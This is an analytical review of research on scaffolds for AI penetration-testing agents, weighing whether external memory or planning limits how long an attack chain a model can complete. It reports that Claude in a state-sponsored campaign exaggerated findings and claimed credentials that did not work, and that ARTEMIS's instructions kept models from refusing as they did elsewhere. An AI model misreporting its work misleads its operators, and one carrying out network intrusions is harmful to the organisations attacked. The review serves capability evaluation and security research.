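An agent's scaffold can store findings in a database outside the working context, choose which ones to show the model at each step, or divide the attack among several agents that each read only their own part. If these aids let a model complete longer chains, they may be making up for limits in its working context. But most of them also help the model plan, give it ready-made tools or run it more often, so a higher success rate doesn't by itself show that memory was the problem.

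### From a task tree to a database

*PentestGPT* (2023) introduced an early agent built around this idea. Its developers had found that models lost track of a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses) and concentrated on the current task, so they divided the work among three sessions of a language model. The reasoning session keeps a task tree of what the agent has tried, what it has found and what to explore next. A second session turns the chosen task into commands, and a third condenses the output so that the reasoning session receives short reports instead of raw logs.

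*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) reports that PentestGPT, which uses a task tree, did better on 13 practice machines than models without one, but that it still lost context and invented commands in long sessions. This comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, because the task tree also guides the model's choice of next step. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of attacks that give an ordinary Linux user administrator access, examined context management and high-level guidance in separate research questions.

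In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a memory mechanism to counter forgetting. They report that the agent outperformed earlier ones at taking full control of systems. However, it also had a more reliable collection of exploits, so its overall lead doesn't show how much the memory contributed.

The current version of PentestGPT stores its full history in a database. One model role, the Supervisor, picks the next task, and another, the Executor, carries it out. Every call starts a new session with no earlier conversation in it. The Supervisor receives only a selection from the database, including the open tasks, four recently closed ones, six recent observations and anything the current tasks depend on. In the garden-centre attack, the password from step 3 would still be in the database at step 20, but the Supervisor might not receive it unless a current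 task depended on it.

PentestGPT's maintainers noticed that the agent sometimes kept surveying the same parts of a target without moving on to exploitation. They suggest that early findings may have dropped out of the Supervisor's context, or that the Supervisor may have kept dividing the work into smaller surveys without starting an attack. Better memory would help only in the first case.

### Extra memory for PentestGPT

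Lovelace and colleagues tested the memory explanation by adding another set of notes to both versions of PentestGPT, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. In the current version, the software copied every observation into these notes, and the Supervisor could read them before it ordered another survey.

| Practice machine | Extra notes | Runs solved | Average Supervisor decisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
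| Metasploitable 2 | No | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | $0.82 |
| Metasploitable 2 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 3.0 | $0.79 |
| Bob | No | 3 of 3 | 9.3 | $5.99 |
| Bob | Yes | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $5.98 |
| Tr0ll | No | 3 of 3 | 9.0 | $3.60 |
| Tr0ll | Yes | 3 of 3 | 6.3 | $3.04 |

The notes couldn't raise the success rate, because the agent solved every machine without them. On Tr0ll, the agent needed fewer decisions with the notes, but it hadn't repeated any surveys without them, so the notes had no lost work to prevent. Costs also varied between identical runs, from $1.84 to $10.28 on Bob without notes. Lovelace and colleagues accept that these attacks were too short to test the idea. Shao and colleagues had a similar problem with their first reminder test, in which most runs failed before the reminder could matter.

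The Supervisor's context held only a small part of the record at each decision, yet Opus 4.8 completed all 14 subtasks on Bob and Tr0ll every time. A strong model can therefore complete a chain of this length with little of its own history in context, as long as the scaffold keeps the record. However, solutions to these machines are public, and the model may have learned them in training.

The older version of PentestGPT, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved Metasploitable 2 in all five runs. It stalled on Bob after 7 of the 14 subtasks, and on Tr0ll after 9 in one run and 7 in another. In the longer Tr0ll run, the agent found a file whose name was the password, but it tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten rounds guessing. In the other, it analysed a recording of network traffic again as though it had never seen it, which looks like forgetting. However, it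 stalled only later, after making a new discovery and misreading it.

From these three runs, Lovelace and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by planning, not memory, because they had useful evidence and didn't act on it. But the researchers tested extra memory notes in the older version only on Metasploitable 2, which it already solved every time. The notes didn't change the number of rounds it needed, and they nearly tripled the reasoning time per round, from 99 to 287 seconds. The researchers didn't test the notes on Tr0ll, where the agent had shown signs of forgetting. The older version trims its conversation to about forty messages, so it could well have lost findings on Tr0ll.

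Better evidence of a planning failure comes from three exploratory runs by Claude Opus 5 on a target with a longer chain. Each run used all 60 of its decisions without gaining a foothold. The Supervisor ordered 24 to 26 surveys and 27 to 32 tests per run, and the final records of two runs contained no attempt at exploitation. It never repeated a task with the same objective, as it might have if it had forgotten the answers, but kept asking narrower questions about the same two services. These runs had the extra notes turned off, so they don't show whether the notes would have helped.

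Poor planning can also make an agent run out of context. Lovelace and colleagues cite a finding from *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that agents can use up their context on unpromising branches before they finish a chain. A larger window would let such an agent continue for longer, but the agent might use the extra room to explore more unpromising branches.

### Higher-level actions in Incalmo

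Another way to help a model is to let it accomplish more with each step. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built Incalmo, a system in which the model plans an attack using five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Conventional software carries out each task with ready-made tools. Incalmo also includes a database of everything the attack has revealed about the network, which the model can query, and a service that works out possible routes to a target.

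Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, with five attempts per network. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database, in at least one attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with only a command line and a prompt written with expert help. This criterion is lenient. Even with Incalmo, the model obtained every critical asset on only 9 networks.

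Singer and colleagues also examined why agents failed with the command line. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90% of the agents' tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and the agents used incorrect commands for another 6 to 41%. Singer and colleagues also blame "context bloat", the build-up of low-level detail in the history. In their example, an agent had run 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens, about a quarter of a 200,000-token window. If context hurt its performance, the cause was probably this excess detail rather than a lack of space.

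To find out which parts of Incalmo mattered, Singer and colleagues removed them separately on a smaller set of networks.

| What the model could use | Networks with at least one success |
|---|---|
| High-level tasks, database and route service | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| High-level tasks only | 1 to 5 fewer |
| 19 low-level actions, database and route service | 0 of 10 for all ten models |
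| A command line only | 2 of 10 for the larger models |

No model succeeded with external memory unless it also had high-level tasks. High-level tasks alone were enough on some networks, and adding the memory and route service brought further successes. This is some of the most direct evidence that external information helps agents attack networks. However, the route service suggests where to go next, so part of the gain may come from better planning. The low-level version's fixed menu of actions may also have held models back, since they did slightly better with an ordinary command line.

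The effect of high-level tasks fits the compounding formula. Suppose that an attack takes 60 commands and that the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the scaffold bundles them into 12 tasks with the same success rate per task, then:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046  
0.95¹² ≈ 0.540

In this invented example, shortening the chain by bundling commands raises the chance of finishing from about 5% to 54%, with no change in the model's memory or its success rate per decision. Real bundling also replaces commands that the model might get wrong with tested software and keeps raw output out of the history. Incalmo's advantage could come from any of these changes.

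To see how much the tested software contributed, Singer and colleagues also ran the system with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in its place, allowing the model up to ten interactions to carry out each task. The system still succeeded on all three networks when Sonnet 3.5 took over only moving between machines, but it succeeded on none when Sonnet 3.5 took over all five tasks, even though the planner was the same.

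External memory also helps only if the model consults it. In one attempt, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, took over all 15 outward-facing web servers twice, wasting 35 minutes. Other models obtained one critical asset and stopped, although they could have asked the route service for more paths. Forgetting can't explain such failures if the information was available on request.

Incalmo's tools also give the model part of the solution. Anthropic, whose staff worked on the research with Carnegie Mellon University, says in its summary that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones. The result therefore shows how much a well-prepared scaffold can add, but it doesn't measure what an attacker would gain on an unfamiliar network.

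### Stronger models with less help

If scaffolding makes up for a model's weaknesses, stronger models should need less of it. *Cochise* (2026), which describes a simple scaffold for penetration testing, reports that researchers gradually replaced complex early scaffolds with simpler ones and more capable models. It also reports that higher-level actions still help smaller models with attacks across several machines.

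Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. With only a command line and standard tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without finding the target network. With Incalmo, it took data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in 2 of 5 attempts. In the attempt Anthropic describes, it took data from at least two databases.

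Memory has little to do with this difference. Sonnet 3.5 gave up before it had found anything it would need to remember. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a well-known flaw and wrote a working exploit for it, which took specialist skill. Anthropic likewise attributes the gap to knowledge and technical skill, and to a better response when the first approach fails. It infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already plan the attack, because the model succeeded once the toolkit handled the details.

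Without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still could make no meaningful progress on 5 of 9 simulated networks. Anthropic likewise wrote in its announcement that the model succeeds on only "a minority of the networks" without custom tools (quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The comparison doesn't include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it can't show how much the toolkit's benefit shrank between the two models.

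Singer and colleagues found that the aid could matter more than model size. On nine of their ten networks, small models with Incalmo did better than large models with a command line. However, all of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Claude Mythos Preview later built complete exploits in ExploitBench with a plain scaffold, which suggests that a strong enough model doesn't need elaborate help, at least within a single program.

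### Dividing an attack among agents

Using a team of agents can keep each agent's history short. In the garden-centre attack, one agent might search the staff folder while another examines the deliveries machine. Neither has to read the other's logs, but the second agent will get the password only if a planner recognises that it is important and passes it on. The team still depends on memory and judgement, which the planner now mostly has to provide.

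*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of agents built to attack flaws it had not been told about. A planning agent explores the target system and decides which subagents to launch. On 14 real flaws, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent frameworks. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weakness of single agents to difficulty with long-range planning and with exploring many possible flaws. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving each agent a shorter history.

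The same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds and ranked it against human testers. In ARTEMIS, where a supervisor directs several subagents, GPT-5 outperformed half of the human participants. In OpenAI's Codex it outperformed only two people, and in CyAgent it finished below everyone else.

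Besides its memory, ARTEMIS differs from the others in running several subagents at once, nearly three on average and as many as eight, so it could do more work in the same period. Because of its instructions, models that refused to continue in some other scaffolds did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The choice of model also mattered. A version that used Claude Sonnet 4 for its subagents submitted as many flaws as the GPT-5 version but performed differently, which the study attributes to gaps in security knowledge.

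*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) runs several different scaffolds together, with a shared board for their findings. It argues that the best scaffold is a combination, because results vary so much between scaffolds. If the scaffolds fail on different tasks, a combination can do better simply by making more varied attempts. Such a gain would be weak evidence about whether any one agent had forgotten something.

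### An attack graph as memory

dos Santos (2026), in *Thinking in Graphs*, makes the strongest claim for external memory. Many people believe that AI agents can't link separate flaws into a complete attack. dos Santos argues that this describes agents that keep their findings as a flat list in the context window, and that the models themselves are capable of it. On this view, what the agents lack is a suitable representation of the attack. The proposed remedy, ChainGraph, is a database that stores findings, credentials and machines as points, and records how each one leads to others as links. To find a complete chain, the agent asks the database for the shortest path from a starting point to the goal.

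In the garden-centre attack, the graph would link the staff folder to the old password, the password to an account on the booking system, and the account to the deliveries machine. If the agent had recorded all three links, the database would return the whole route even if the model could no longer recall the folder. This makes a graph more useful than a plain list when many findings interact.

However, dos Santos demonstrated the database without testing any agents. He wrote the example graph by hand, using 48 points and 50 links to represent a fictional attack on a company with five machines. The database found a seven-hop path from a minor weakness to full control. No model attacked the network or tried to find the same path both with and without the graph, so the example can't show that representation had limited agents.

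The claim about context windows is especially hard to assess because the example is so small. The full data took up about 3,500 tokens and the path returned by the database took up about 54, a reduction of 98%. But 3,500 tokens would fit easily in any current context window. Dos Santos expects the saving to grow in larger attacks, which is plausible, but the figures for those attacks are projections.

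The hand-written links also supply much of the reasoning that an agent would have to do itself. An agent must recognise that a password opens a particular account before it can record the link. If it misses the connection, it will leave the link out, and the database can't return any path that depends on it. dos Santos acknowledges that filling the graph reliably from real tool output is the main unsolved problem.

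dos Santos also cites an earlier benchmark of his own, in which models covered 21 to 54% of the attack paths when used directly and 96 to 100% with a structured scaffold. That scaffold coordinated the attack and tracked the agent's beliefs about the network, but it didn't use the new graph. The result supports scaffolding in general. It doesn't show that a graph is better than a simpler record, or that better memory caused the improvement.

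### Models, workflows and human operators

In *Mythos*, an opinion article for SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that the workflow around a model matters more than the model. In their view, earlier models could already do what Mythos Preview does if they had a good scaffold and perhaps a few more attempts. They say the change is that the work now requires little engineering.

The best comparisons don't support the broad version of this argument. O'Connor and Roccia suggest that more engineering would close the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, but they offer no experiment to show this and had not used Mythos Preview themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview in the same scaffold, so a good workflow did not make those two models equal. Their point about engineering is more persuasive, because it agrees with the move towards simpler scaffolds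 that *Cochise* describes.

A real espionage campaign shows how much a scaffold and its operators can add to a model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, but they built their own framework to connect Claude to these tools, divide the attack into smaller technical tasks and keep track of the attack's state between sessions.

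Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved important decisions, such as when to move from surveying a network to exploiting it. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so someone had to check its results.

Human review can make a long chain easier to complete even if the people do little of the work. If an operator checks the results after each stage, a false finding is less likely to carry over into the next one, and the agent has to complete several shorter chains instead of one long one. The framework also preserved the attack's state, and Anthropic's account includes no comparable attack without the framework or the operators, so the campaign doesn't show whether Claude could keep track of a whole operation by itself.

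### Interpreting a gain from external memory

If a fair test showed that external memory lets an agent complete longer chains, the agent's working context must have been limiting it in some way, because it did better when given its old findings. The remedy, though, would be the external memory rather than a larger context, and the model might even read less text at each step than before.

In the earlier formula, external memory raises *m*, the probability that the agent has and uses an old fact. The calculation is the same whether a new model remembers more or an old model gets a better database. Under the context explanation, longer chains come from the model, so that explanation would be wrong in the second case even though memory had been the obstacle.

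Researchers could test why external memory helps by running one model with and without it, at both a small and a large context limit. If the memory helps only at the small limit, the agent probably lost findings when its history no longer fit in the context. If it helps just as much when the full history fits, the model probably failed to use text it already had, which is a limit of effective context in the strict sense.

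The stored notes would have to contain only facts that the agent had already found. If they also included suggestions for what to do next, like those from Incalmo's route service, any gain could come from better planning rather than from the stored facts. A separate test could add those suggestions to the same facts to see how much further the agent gets.
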